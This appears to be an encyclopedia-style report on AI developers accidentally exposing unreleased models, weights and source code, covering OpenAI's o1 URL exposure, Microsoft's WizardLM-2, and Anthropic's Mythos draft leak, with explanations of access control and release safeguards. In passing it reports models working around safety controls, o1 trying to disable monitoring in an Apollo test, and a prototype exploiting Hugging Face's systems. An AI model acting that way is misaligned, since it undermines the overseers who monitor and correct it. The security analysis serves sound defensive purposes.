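# Accidental Early Exposure of Unreleased AI Models and Source Code by Their Developers

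## How AI models and coding tools are released, and what can get out early

An accidental exposure occurs when an AI developer or one of its partners unintentionally makes something available to outsiders, who can reach it without breaking in. In November 2024, people could use OpenAI's o1 model through a web address before its launch. In March 2026, Anthropic left a draft announcement of its Claude Mythos model in a public file store and published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, inside a software package. These errors are usually mundane, such as a setting left at its default or a list of files that includes too much. They occur in the process of getting models and software to customers.

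### From training to public launch

A language model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that together determine the model's answers. Training produces several versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes taking "snapshots" at various points in training and keeping different versions, including a "helpful-only" one without any safeguards. These versions exist inside the company before any customer has seen one, and some have fewer safeguards than the version that eventually goes on sale.

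The same document gives the dates for Mythos Preview. Early signs in training pointed to a very capable model, so Anthropic held its first 24-hour internal review of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) before letting staff use it widely. Internal use of an early version began on 24 February 2026. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for risks such as help with cyberattacks. By 26 March, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (2026), the company was also trying out a new model with early-access customers (selected clients who use a product before its launch). On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to a limited set of organisations for defensive security work and would not offer it to the general public.

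A model meant for everyone goes through more release stages. Before launching Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic put it through internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) and adversarial testing by outsiders, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company then sold it through its own apps and developer platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each of which has its own settings.

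Fable 5 has a restricted version, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, confirms that the two share identical weights. Only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1. Because there is no separate model to withhold, Anthropic relies on access permissions to keep ordinary customers from using it.

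People set permissions like these throughout a release. Staff at the developer decide which colleagues can select a new model and which testers and customers go on the access list, and someone decides when the model appears on a partner's cloud. Meanwhile, other staff prepare the announcement, uploading drafts and images to the content management system behind the company's website. Nolan reported that files uploaded to Anthropic's system were public unless someone had marked them private.

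### Why finished models wait

Six weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its limited release. Such gaps exist partly because some faults appear only in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says that the model's most worrying behaviour emerged after the 24-hour review, while staff were using it under monitoring. Rare faults take a lot of use to find. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 internally, it found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked, and a short test could easily miss a fault that rare.

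Giving governments early access can add to the wait before release. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for early federal access to powerful models. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advised developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for this in their release timelines. According to another firm's summary, McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, this period comes before other partners get access, so it may lengthen the time in which a model exists but even favoured customers do not have it. Anthropic has committed to early government access for models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

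Developers also deploy models internally, for use by their own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal deployment is "upstream" of public release because companies can use their most capable systems to speed up the research that produces the next ones. Anthropic staff came to use Mythos Preview "quite broadly", often with more freedom to act and less human supervision than earlier models had, according to a passage of the system card reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. Some models may never be released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that economic and strategic incentives could rapidly increase the number of systems that companies run only internally. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), Mills reported that by November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI held unreleased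 models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

A large developer therefore nearly always has something that could be exposed. A model in wide internal use has to be accessible to staff, who need a name for it, a menu or command to select it, and an account with the right permission.

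### From source code to a package registry

Coding tools take a shorter route to release. Claude Code is a harness, software that gives a model tools, instructions and limits. Customers install only the harness, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Programmers write the harness as source code, which people can read. A build program then combines and compresses that code into a form that computers can run but people find hard to follow. It may also produce a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code back to the original. Someone packs the result into an archive and uploads it to a package registry, a public service from which other developers download software. The usual registry for JavaScript programs is npm.

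Packing the files is the step that needs the most care. npm's *Publishing what you mean to publish* explains that when a programmer runs the publish command, npm gathers all the files in the current folder and then leaves some out. The programmer can control the selection with an ignore list or an allow list. An ignore list names the files to leave out, and npm packs the rest. An allow list names the files to include, and npm adds only the few it always packs, such as the README. npm's *Developers* guide warns that without either list, "pretty much everything in that folder will be exposed by default".

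When a programmer leaves a necessary file off an allow list, the program breaks and somebody soon complains. But the program still works when a confidential file is missing from an ignore list, so nothing prompts anyone to look inside the package. If a project has no .npmignore file, npm uses its .gitignore file, which many projects already have to keep certain files out of the team's shared code store. Once someone creates an .npmignore file, npm follows that instead, even if it is empty, so files that .gitignore excluded can enter the package.

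Programmers can easily check a package before publishing it. The command "npm pack" builds the archive that would be published and saves it on the programmer's own machine, where a person or a script can read the list of contents.

### Switches, names and checks

Software companies commonly test a release in a staging environment, an internal copy of their systems kept apart from production, the live systems that customers use. A developer might put next month's model menu on its staging site for staff to try while the production site still shows the current one. If outsiders can reach the staging site, they can see the new menu early. Nolan notes that pre-release images from Epic Games and Nintendo have leaked through staging servers or the networks that deliver content to users.

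Companies also test in production with feature flags, which are switches in a program that show or hide a finished feature for chosen users without a new release. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes a team rewriting part of a city-building game. The team ships the new code to everyone in the live program, but the flag at first turns it on only for staff, identified by a cookie (a small piece of data) in their browsers. Later the team turns it on for a random 1% of players, and finally for all. Companies like feature flags partly because they can ship the code before announcing the feature, which may have to wait for a marketing campaign. As a result, outsiders often already have a hidden feature or could get it with a single request.

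The request includes a model identifier, a short text name that specifies which model to use. According to the wiki page *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the public model's identifier is "claude-fable-5" and the restricted model's is "claude-mythos-5". Anyone who knows the first could guess the second, but this should do no harm because identifiers are not meant to work as passwords.

Whether it does harm depends on server-side authorisation, a check on the developer's own servers that a user is allowed to have what they requested, whatever their screen shows. Suppose a customer with access only to Fable 5 edits a request to name Mythos 5. With the check in place, the server looks up the account and refuses, but if the developer has only left Mythos 5 off the customer's menu, the server answers. *Broken Access Controls*, a piece of web-security guidance, states that access control works only in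 trusted code on the server, where the user cannot alter it, and that the server should refuse requests by default except for public resources. It also warns that users may manipulate cookies to gain privileges, which is a reason not to rely on a cookie like the one in Hodgson's game for anything confidential. A feature flag is convenient for managing releases, but it provides protection only when the server enforces it.

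### Four things that can get out

What an outsider gains from an error, and whether the developer can undo it, depends mostly on which of four things has escaped.

| What gets out | What an outsider gains | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| A description of a model (a draft announcement, a name in a menu) | Knowledge of plans, timing and claimed abilities | It can remove the page, but not the knowledge or the copies |
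| Access to a model | Use of the model, and its answers, while access lasts | Yes, by cutting access off; answers already collected stay out |
| The source code of a product | Knowledge of how the product works, including hidden features and possible weaknesses; no copy of the model | Only in part: it can withdraw the package, but not the copies |
| Weights | The model itself, to run and alter without the developer | No, once someone else has a copy |

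Access is the easiest kind of exposure to reverse because the model never leaves the developer's servers. In June 2026, for reasons unrelated to accidental exposure, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user, as it recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. General access to Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. An outsider who has reached a model by mistake is much easier to cut off, provided the developer notices. Access is more serious when the model lacks safeguards, because an outsider can do more with it in the same time than with the version prepared for the public.

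Source code is harder to pull back because it is small, easy to copy, and valuable for what readers can learn from it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. How much a leak reveals depends on the code. The program that trains a model may contain years of such know-how, while a harness like Claude Code mostly shows how a company puts a trained model to work, which may still interest competitors.

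Weights differ from anything else that can get out early because they let someone run a model without paying to train it. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model once one has the weights costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The holder still needs suitable computers and knowledge of the model's structure, which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND judges that, with these in place, abusing the model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which offers some protection because they are harder to move unnoticed than a text file.

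One error can release more than one of these. For example, source code may contain the names of unannounced models, so a leak of the code would also release a description.

### Accident, theft and deliberate leak

In a theft, an outsider defeats a protection, for example by using a stolen password. In a deliberate leak, someone the developer trusted with the material, such as an employee or a customer, knowingly passes it on. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Meta had given its model's weights to approved researchers before the weights appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early-access customer. By giving outsiders access, both companies had increased the number of people who could leak the files, though neither had accidentally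 published them itself.

Some apparent leaks are tests that developers arranged. On the public comparison site Arena, formerly LMArena, visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer, and developers may enter unreleased models. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, such a model appears under an anonymous label and normally stays until it has at least 1,000 votes. The developer gets the results privately and can withdraw the model at any time. LMArena has explained that the codenames help companies learn what to release. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared there as "summit", according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*, and a Google image model as "Nano Banana". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 anonymous models from Meta in March 2025 alone, shortly before the company released Llama 4, and 43 including those on the site's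 vision leaderboard. An unknown and unusually good model on such a site is therefore most likely a deliberate test.

An exposure still counts as accidental if someone finds an unreleased page or model by guessing, as long as the server gives it to anyone who sends the same request. Security specialists call this kind of guessing "force browsing", and it includes editing a web address or trying model identifiers until one works. The case is less clear-cut because people who do this are often looking for things the developer did not mean to show. But whatever their intent, they have defeated no protection, and the mistake is the developer's.

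## OpenAI's o1 model reachable through a web address, November 2024

In November 2024, ChatGPT users found OpenAI's o1, an unreleased reasoning model, by guessing its identifier. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released two related models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September. The *o1 System Card*, OpenAI's safety-testing report from that month, covered only those two. The full o1 was due by the end of the year.

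### Two hours on a Friday

Customers could open the preview at its own web address, which Thompson (2024), in *o1*, listed as ChatGPT's usual address followed by "?model=o1-preview". According to The Decoder, several users reported on X that they reached the full model by ending the address with "?model=o1" instead. TestingCatalog's *Hidden o1 model in ChatGPT boasts 200K token context surpassing current versions* (2024) says they found it by reading ChatGPT's raw responses and trying another model name.

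One user posted a link that let others reach the model with a click, and predicted that OpenAI would soon block this access. TechRadar's *ChatGPT o1 model briefly escapes preview mode* (2024), which reproduced the post, put the exposure at a few hours. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s o1 model leaked on Friday and it is wild* put it at about two hours on a Friday.

That Friday was almost certainly 1 November. The posts in TechRadar's article are dated Saturday, 2 November, and the one with the link was written as if the link still worked. Late Friday in California was already Saturday in Europe, which would explain the difference. Tom's Guide reproduced another post dated Monday, 4 November, but placed the leak in the previous week.

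### What OpenAI confirmed and what users reported

OpenAI told both Tom's Guide and Tangermann (*OpenAI Accidentally Leaked Its Upcoming o1 Model*) that it had been "preparing limited external access" to o1 and "ran into an issue", which it had since fixed. It did not say what had gone wrong, how many people had used the model or which version they had used. Tom's Guide noted that OpenAI had not confirmed that people had used the full model.

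All other details came from users, who reported that the model could read images. It described a picture of a SpaceX launch part by part, copied out a text conversation from a screenshot, including the emojis, and spent nearly two minutes on a visual puzzle. Users put its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, at about 200,000 tokens. One Reddit user had given it a data file too long for o1-preview. TechRadar also reported that web search and data analysis were available.

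A model that could both read images and reason for two minutes before answering was probably o1. GPT-4o, ChatGPT's standard model at the time, could read images but did not reason for minutes, and o1-preview reasoned but could not read images. Some of these people could in principle have been using GPT-4o, because a site that receives a model name it does not recognise may fall back on its standard model. The user who posted the link also pointed out that the page labelled the new model only "ChatGPT".

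OpenAI's later documents support the two main reports. OpenAI's *o1 Preview* lists a context window of 128,000 tokens and no image input, while its *o1* lists 200,000 tokens and image input. Users may have read the 200,000 figure in the raw data, since it would be hard to establish by testing in two hours. The reports about tools are less certain. In its safety report a month later, OpenAI wrote that o1 did not support code execution, which ChatGPT uses for data analysis. Either the exposed version had a different set-up, or users mistook buttons on the page for working tools.

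Tangermann also wrote that one user got the model to produce a "full 01 Chain of Thought", which would also have exposed reasoning that OpenAI shows ChatGPT users only in summary. But the user's post, which Tom's Guide reproduced, seems to use the phrase as a name for the model and to describe an ordinary, detailed answer.

### How a web address can select a model

The part of such an address before the question mark identifies the site to open. The part after it is a parameter, a setting that the browser passes to the site, and here it contained a model identifier. ChatGPT's page presumably read the identifier and selected that model for the new conversation, as if the user had picked it from the menu. The browser then sent the user's question to OpenAI's servers with the identifier.

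At this point the server should have checked whether the account was allowed to use o1, but the users' questions apparently went straight to the model.

OpenAI did not publish the root cause, but at least two faults would fit its statement. The servers may have checked only that the user had a valid account and that the model existed, so o1 was hidden only by being left off the menu. That gap would do no harm until someone connected an unreleased model to the live system. Or the servers may have checked each account against a list of permitted users, but someone preparing the "limited external access" had put far too many people on it, for example by selecting all paying customers instead of a test group. Neither fault would have changed how the menu looked.

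Either way, the fault probably appeared only when staff connected o1 to ChatGPT. The preview's web address had used the same format since September, and someone would probably have noticed sooner if deleting "-preview" had worked from the start. OpenAI did not say who was supposed to get access. Its outside safety testers were already using o1, but through other interfaces, so the preparations may have been for a different group.

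### Broken access control

Web-security specialists call this kind of flaw broken access control, meaning that a user can reach something the system should block. Commonly, a feature is missing from the user's screen but still available from the server. PortSwigger's *Access control vulnerabilities and privilege escalation* gives the example of a website that shows the link to its administration page only to administrators. If the server does not also check that the user is an administrator, any user who types the page's address can open it. An obscure address does not solve the problem, because users may discover it in other ways, for instance in the code that the site sends to every browser.

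The users who reached o1 could do so under their own identities. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* distinguishes authentication, which establishes who a user is, from authorisation, which establishes what that user may do. A valid password authenticates a ChatGPT subscriber but does not establish whether they may use o1.

Broken access control ranks first in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on data from over 2.8 million applications. On average, testers found at least one of the category's 40 weaknesses in 3.73% of applications. The ranking does not reflect frequency alone, since cryptographic failures were slightly more common, at 3.80%, but ranked fourth. The true share for broken access control may be higher than 3.73%. OWASP acknowledges that its data mostly reflect what automated tools can test for, and a tool cannot detect that a subscriber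 should not have access to o1 unless someone has configured it with the accounts that should.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) has separate entries for the two faults that could explain the o1 case. Missing authorisation, where the software doesn't check permissions, ranked fourth, up from ninth a year earlier. Incorrect authorisation, where it checks them incorrectly, ranked 17th.

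### Safety testing in progress

On 1 November, o1 was midway through safety testing. OpenAI (2024) released the model and its system card on 5 December. According to the card, outside red-teamers had worked with successive snapshots of o1 from October until early December. The US and UK AI safety institutes also tested a version before release, as did the research organisations Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, and METR, which assesses whether models could pose catastrophic risks.

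OpenAI rated o1 under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules that grades catastrophic risks as low, medium, high or critical. It rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. The overall rating was medium, the highest at which the rules allowed release. The medium rating for biological threats meant that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but could not enable non-experts to create one.

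The public knew none of this on 1 November. A well-informed user might have guessed the overall rating, because o1-preview already had the same one. But the September system card could not cover how safely o1 handled images, because neither of the earlier models accepted them. In OpenAI's tests with requests for forbidden content that combined text and images, o1 avoided an unsafe answer 96% of the time, compared with 99% for GPT-4o. Apollo's results were also not yet public. In one test, Apollo gave o1 a goal to pursue at all costs and led it to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for acting on that goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of runs.

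OpenAI may not have had a final rating yet, because it ran a last round of evaluations before launch. It did not say which snapshot the users had reached. For research, the company kept "pre-mitigation" versions of o1, which lacked the safety training it gives to public models. A version that OpenAI was preparing for outsiders had probably had that training, but the red-teamers received snapshots from different stages of it.

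In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi complained that the o1 OpenAI had evaluated for its December system card seemed to be different from the one it released. On 19 December OpenAI explained that it had run its own safety evaluations on the release version, but that the red-teaming and the Preparedness tests had used a near-final one. OpenAI judged that those results still applied, because the later changes mainly improved how the model followed instructions and formatted its answers.

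### How much harm the exposure did

The exposure seems to have done little harm. OpenAI cut off access within hours, and no weights left its servers. People described harmless uses, such as puzzles, photographs and a maths problem. But customers and competitors learned about the image input and the larger context window five weeks early. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed relaxed about the interest in o1. On 2 November he posted "not that much longer hopefully!", apparently about its release, and joked about how soon people would ask for o2.

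Subscribers also already had access to o1-preview, a model with similar dangerous abilities. OpenAI gave o1 and o1-preview the same rating in every risk category, and o1 did worse on some tests. In professional-level hacking exercises, for example, o1 solved 13% of the tasks and o1-preview solved 16%. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model* reported that OpenAI made o1 available to all ChatGPT Plus and Team subscribers on 5 December, with image analysis, which gave them legitimate access to most of what a few users had reached by editing a web address.

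The same mistake would be much more serious with a model that a developer was withholding because it was dangerous. OpenAI's rules barred the release of a model rated high but allowed the company to keep developing it. Such a model would have an identifier and run on the company's servers like any other, so a missing check could make it available to every subscriber. The exposure would also matter more because no launch would follow a few weeks later. In two hours, a person with a simple script could send thousands of requests, enough to do damage. If the answers included instructions for a weapon or unknown flaws in widely used software, the developer could not get them back.

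The risk from the exposure would depend heavily on which version of o1 outsiders reached. OpenAI had nine specialists discuss radiological and nuclear weapons with a pre-mitigation version, and rated 10 of their 42 conversations as medium risk. The version with safety training refused all the prompts that had led to medium or high ratings.

A developer might also take longer to notice such an exposure. The enthusiasts who found o1 announced it on X at once, but someone looking for help with an attack would have kept quiet. The developer would then depend on its own records, and OWASP warns that without proper logging, such access may go undetected or be impossible to trace to a person. The concern is realistic because outsiders reached the restricted Mythos Preview through a guessed address in 2026.

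### The check that would have stopped it

The basic protection is to refuse access by default. PortSwigger recommends requiring developers to declare who may use each resource. At a company like OpenAI, each new model would start with an empty list of permitted accounts, and the server would have to check that list on every request, whether it came from the menu, an edited address or a program. If an engineer connected o1 to ChatGPT and forgot to set permissions, customers who guessed the model's name would still get an error message.

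Refusing access by default would have prevented the exposure if OpenAI's servers were making no check, but not if someone had put the wrong group of customers on the list. To catch that mistake, OpenAI needed a test that requested o1 by name from an ordinary subscriber's account and failed unless the server refused. The test could not use a staff account, because staff may be entitled to use o1. It would also have to send a real request, since an employee who only looked at the menu on 1 November would have seen nothing wrong. A script could run this test on the live system every time someone added a model or changed its permissions.

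## Model weights published too early or without clearance, 2024 and 2025

A developer that publishes weights by mistake cannot end the exposure by closing a gap on its own servers, as OpenAI could with o1, because anyone who has downloaded the files can keep running the model. In the confirmed cases so far, the developer planned to release the weights anyway but published them too early or without an approval. The best documented case is WizardLM-2, which Microsoft researchers released in April 2024 without a required safety test.

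### WizardLM-2

WizardLM-2 was a family of three language models from a Beijing-based team at Microsoft Research Asia. The largest had 141 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The team built it by further training Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral. According to the team's description, which survives on a re-uploaded copy (Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*), people comparing answers rated the model only slightly below a version of GPT-4 from the previous November.

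The team posted the models on GitHub and Hugging Face, two public sites for sharing code and models. It took them down a few hours later, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Accounts differ on whether the release came on Monday, 15 April or the next day, so it is unclear exactly how long the models were available. On 16 April the team apologised on X, in a post that Android Authority reproduced. The team wrote that it had not released a model for months and was "unfamiliar with the new release process". It said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which measures how readily a model produces insults, threats and similar text, and was completing the test quickly.

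An employee told The Information that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every AI model before publication, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The board tested whether a model would carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content. Microsoft has described the board as a joint body with OpenAI that reviews models above certain capability thresholds before their first release, with processes dating from 2021. The company declined to comment to 404 Media, so the only explanation of the error comes from the team itself.

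Unlike the o1 exposure, this release was deliberate, and the researchers announced the model with benchmark results. But they accidentally released it without the clearance their employer required, and apparently nothing in the upload process stopped them.

The missed test might not have found much. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had the testing firm Vijil test WizardLM-2 with 9,900 provocative prompts that same week. The model scored 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for the Mixtral model it was built on. The largest difference was on prompts meant to draw out insults, where WizardLM-2 passed 96.5% of the time and Mixtral 75.6%. The comparison favors WizardLM-2 because the Mixtral version was a base model, which had not been trained to answer politely or refuse. OctoAI was also offering WizardLM-2 to its customers, and Vijil was selling the tests. Still, nothing in the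 results suggests that the model was unusually toxic. Microsoft does not seem to have released it again.

### How a model repository works

Each model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, has a repository, which is an online folder containing the weights, a description and a configuration file that lists details such as the number of layers. An employee fills it by running a command that names a folder on their computer and the destination repository.

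A Hugging Face repository can be public or private, and only members of the organisation that owns a private repository can open it. The Decoder reported that the site hosts nearly as many private models as public ones. A company can upload a model privately days before launch, check that everything works and then publish it by changing one setting. The model can be exposed early if someone changes the setting too soon or never makes the repository private. Hugging Face's upload tools create a public repository unless the user or the organisation has chosen otherwise.

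Developers can also "gate" a public repository by setting conditions that people must meet before they can download the files. *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry* (vaidyas, 2026) describes gating as a boundary that the model's owner defines. Meta (2024), for example, requires people to share their contact information before they download Llama 3.1. Gating can show a developer who has downloaded a copy, but it gives no control over what that person does with it.

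Once a repository is public, copies multiply quickly, often without anyone intending to archive it. A typical model page includes a few lines of code that download the weights and run the model. The software saves the files on the user's computer, so everyone who tries the model this way ends up with a copy. Hosting companies load new models onto their servers, and hobbyists convert them into smaller formats and upload the results under their own names. A script can do much of this automatically whenever a new model appears.

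The size of the files slows downloaders only a little. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the largest WizardLM-2 model takes up about 282 gigabytes. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download it in under 40 minutes.

### Why deletion does not recall the copies

The WizardLM team deleted its repositories, but 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. The withdrawal also increased interest in the model. OctoAI described a surge, with Reddit users clamouring for a model they presumed to be toxic. More than two years later, in July 2026, the copy on Hugging Face showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. In October 2026, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page listed the model as available through a commercial service at $0.62 per million tokens.

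A developer can ask websites to take copies down, as Meta did in 2023 after someone posted its first LLaMA model on the forum 4chan. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that users had promptly put the model on sites including GitHub and Hugging Face. Such requests do not remove copies on private computers or stop people from exchanging files directly. Microsoft had a further difficulty with WizardLM-2, because its files carried the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute them.

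Microsoft has since withdrawn other open models, with similar results. *Lens* (2026), a research paper it published in May 2026, describes an image generator with 3.8 billion parameters. Microsoft later removed a faster version, Lens-Turbo, from Hugging Face, and the software maker SceneWorks then reassembled it from public copies. According to SceneWorks' *Lens-Turbo*, a comparison of the numbers in the files showed that each part was identical to its public source. Microsoft released another image model, Mage-Flow, under the permissive MIT licence on 22 July 2026 (ComfyUI Wiki, *Mage-Flow*, 2026). It removed that model too, apparently around the end of the month, and a user re-uploaded an archived copy. Microsoft gave no public reason for either removal, so the releases may not have been mistakes. Both cases show that copies of a withdrawn model can remain available even when the developer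 is a large company and the model is of fairly specialised interest.

Withdrawing a model can also make it harder for users to tell what they are running. After the WizardLM-2 episode, the team's older models disappeared from Hugging Face too, although the team later had a page there with ten models, including at least one of its older coding models (Hugging Face, *WizardLM Team*). In *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, ethanc8 (2024) collected links to copies without checking that they matched the originals, and advised caution in using them. Someone could alter a model, for instance to make it write insecure code, and upload it under the original name. The Mage-Flow copy comes with checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, but M-vdBerg, in *Mage-Flow*, can vouch only that the files match the ones M-vdBerg downloaded. Once the official repository is gone, a new user has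 to trust that those files were the originals or find an independent copy to compare.

### Models that appeared shortly before launch

Other open models have appeared on these sites early, usually by days or hours. In the clearest reported case, an Nvidia employee accidentally uploaded a parent directory to Hugging Face shortly before the company released Nemotron 3 Nano on 15 December 2025. Winkler's *Innovative and almost completely open-source* reports that a Reddit user noticed the upload. A parent directory is the folder that contains the working folder, so uploading it also uploads everything stored next to the intended files. npm warns about a similar packaging mistake, in which a programmer publishes whatever happens to be in a folder. Winkler does not list what Nvidia's directory contained, so it is unclear whether the weights were in it.

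OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b also surfaced before their release on 5 August 2025, the date on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Shortly before the release, screenshots circulated of repositories with the same model names under two unfamiliar accounts, "yofo-deepcurrent" and "yofo-wildflower". TaoDaily's *Leak suggests OpenAI's open-source AI model release is imminent* noted that the accounts' members included OpenAI staff and that the repositories had since disappeared. A configuration file had also leaked.

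OpenAI joked about the leak in its launch announcement. In a sample conversation, a user tells gpt-oss-120b that details about it "have leaked onto the internet in the last couple days" and asks how many experts it has per layer, a number typically included in a configuration file. (Experts are parts of a model, only some of which process any given token.) OpenAI thereby confirmed that information had leaked but did not explain how, and there is no good evidence that anyone obtained the weights before launch. If staff were testing the repositories and had left them public, the only consequence for OpenAI was that people learned about the models a few days early.

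The case of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, is more doubtful. A copy seems to have circulated on 4chan shortly before Meta released the model on 23 July 2024. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* gave its size as about 764 gigabytes and said the owner of a Hugging Face repository had apparently failed to make it private in time. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* also traced the leak to Hugging Face, but gave the size as almost 820 gigabytes and put the word "accidentally" in quotation marks. Neither account identifies the owner, and Meta does not seem to have confirmed either version. Someone with early access could have leaked the files deliberately, as happened with the first LLaMA.

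No reliable account confirms that the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, were visible early. Outsiders could still see the release coming without anyone making a mistake, because programs for running the model were developed in public. Willison found in *Qwen 3 offers a case study* that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, had added support for Qwen3 three weeks before the launch. Work on another such program had begun more than a month ahead. Anyone following this work could read the new model's name and some of its design. Alibaba presumably accepted this so that people could run Qwen3 on its first day.

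### The record for closed models

No developer is known to have accidentally published the weights of a closed frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time that outsiders can use only through servers the developer controls. The accidental releases found in news coverage, company statements and repository pages from 2024 to 2026 all involved models intended for open release. The two irreversible leaks that RAND discussed, from Meta and Mistral, involved people who had been given access.

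This is fairly strong evidence that no such model has leaked and spread widely, since users would have recognised it and someone would have announced it, but it is weaker evidence that no developer has ever exposed closed weights. If an employee made a private repository public for ten minutes and nobody downloaded it, the company would have little reason to tell anyone. Anyone who did get a copy might also keep quiet.

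Closed weights are less likely to be published by accident because no normal step of a release involves uploading them to a public site. But some companies, including OpenAI, develop both open and closed models. They have staff who know how to publish weights, and the command that uploads open weights works the same way on files that must never be published.

A leak of a closed model's weights would have far worse consequences than any of the cases above. Microsoft missed a test before releasing WizardLM-2, but it had intended to let people download the model, and the model it was based on was already public. Nvidia and OpenAI were about to publish their models anyway. The developer of a closed model has no such plan, and anyone with the weights could retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer would also no longer be able to respond to later discoveries. After an internal research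 prototype was involved in exploiting Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. It could do so only because it still had sole control of the weights.

### Blocking the upload until the tests are done

Microsoft already had a rule that would have prevented the WizardLM-2 release, but it relied on researchers remembering it. A release system that held the only credentials for publishing under the company's name would be more reliable. Researchers would submit finished models to this system, which would publish them only after the safety board had signed off on every item on the test list, including toxicity. It should also record a checksum of the files the board approved, so that nobody could test one version and publish another.

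A few release staff would control this system, and everyone else could upload only to private repositories. The company would also have to limit who can take finished weights out of its internal storage, because staff who can copy them to their own computers can publish them from any account, not just the company's official one. The GitHub page for WizardLM was under an account called "nlpxucan", and the gpt-oss repositories appeared under accounts that did not bear OpenAI's name.

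Nvidia's employee was apparently preparing a release that the company wanted, so requiring approval would not have caught the mistake. To catch such a mistake, the release system needs an allow list of the model's files and should reject any upload that contains anything else. Staff could then upload to a private repository first and check that the files aren't public by having a colleague without access to the organisation try to open it.

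## Anthropic's draft announcement of Claude Mythos, March 2026

On the evening of 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could read them without logging in. One was a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic believed posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The files did not include the model's weights or provide access to it, but cybersecurity shares fell sharply the next day.

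### What the files contained

The figure of 3,000 comes from Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge whom Fortune asked to review the material. According to Nolan, many of the files were banners, logos and other images left over from old blog posts. The title of one image referred to an employee's parental leave.

The draft post looked ready to publish, with headings and a publication date. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the draft as describing Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft also warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic therefore planned to offer the model first to organisations that would use it to strengthen their own code.

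The draft also introduced "Capybara", a new tier of models larger and more expensive than Opus, the company's top line at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) explains that there were two versions of the post, which differed only in the model's name. In the Capybara version, the name had been replaced in the title and text, but the subtitle still said "Claude Mythos". Anthropic was apparently choosing between the two names for the model.

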